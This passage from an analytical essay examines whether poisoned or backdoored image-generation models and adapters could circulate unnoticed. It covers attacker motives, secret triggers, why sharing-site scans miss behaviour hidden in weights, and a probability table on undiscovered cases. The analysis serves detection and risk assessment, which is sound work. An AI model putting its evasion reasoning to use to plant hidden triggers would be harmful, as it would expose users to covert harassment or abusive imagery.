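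Poisoning has some advantages over them. A poisoned model keeps producing the pictures without further work, and a victim can't block it as they would an abusive account. It also gives the attacker an excuse. Chen and colleagues point out that someone whose adapter keeps drawing a company's logo could call it a random artefact. That excuse would be much less believable for a hateful meme that appears whenever someone asks for a cat, but it might work for an adapter that only occasionally draws nudity. These advantages probably appeal most to a patient attacker who wants to stay hidden, while pranksters and most harassers have little reason to be patient.

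### How much the lack of known cases means

A poisoned generator becomes a known case only if somebody sees the unwanted picture, suspects more than an ordinary mistake, traces it to the model and makes the finding public. Most people would probably assume the picture was a mistake. Gangwar reasonably treated the disturbing pictures from ChatGPT and Gemini as a glitch. A user who got similar pictures from a poisoned adapter might do the same, delete the adapter and try another.

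Sharing sites are unlikely to catch poisoned models, because their scans mostly look for malicious code. Hugging Face disabled PoisonGPT after its creators had publicly admitted what it was, and the company acknowledged to Vice that methods for examining models can miss critical aspects of their behaviour. That limitation may also explain why the confirmed attacks involve code. vpnMentor could read the ComfyUI extension, and Ali could watch what the adapter files did when a program loaded them, but neither method reveals behaviour hidden in the weights.

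A simple calculation shows how much this matters. Suppose $n$ poisoned models are in circulation, and each has an independent chance $d$ of becoming publicly known. The chance that none of them is known is

$$P(\text{no known cases}) = (1-d)^n$$

| Chance that each case becomes known, $d$ | 5 poisoned models | 20 poisoned models | 100 poisoned models |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 3% | Less than 0.001% | Practically zero |
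| 10% | 59% | 12% | 0.003% |
| 1% | 95% | 82% | 37% |

If half of all cases became known, even five poisoned models would very probably have produced at least one public report. If only one in a hundred became known, 100 poisoned models would still leave a 37% chance of no reports, and it would take about 300 to reduce that chance to 5%. Three hundred is about 0.03% of the adapters trained on Civitai in a single month, according to the figure Chen's team cites.

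Nobody knows $d$, and it must vary a lot between attacks. It is probably high for a popular generator that produces a hateful meme for "a photo of a cat", since thousands of people would see the result and could easily reproduce it. The lack of reports is therefore good evidence that no such attack has lasted long on a widely used service. It is very weak evidence against the existence of adapters with a secret trigger, since only the attacker and perhaps a few customers would set the trigger off.

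The table can't show that poisoned models exist, either. We would expect no confirmed cases if there were none, and most possible attackers have easier options, so the true number may well be small. Discoveries also wouldn't be fully independent, because one well-publicised case would make people much more suspicious of strange pictures, and several older cases might then come to light together.

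Attacks that go unnoticed will usually be ones that few ordinary users encounter. Targeted harassment could be an exception, because a small community might see the pictures repeatedly while other users see nothing wrong. A site that doesn't test the model with the words the community uses could easily mistake the members' complaints for isolated glitches.
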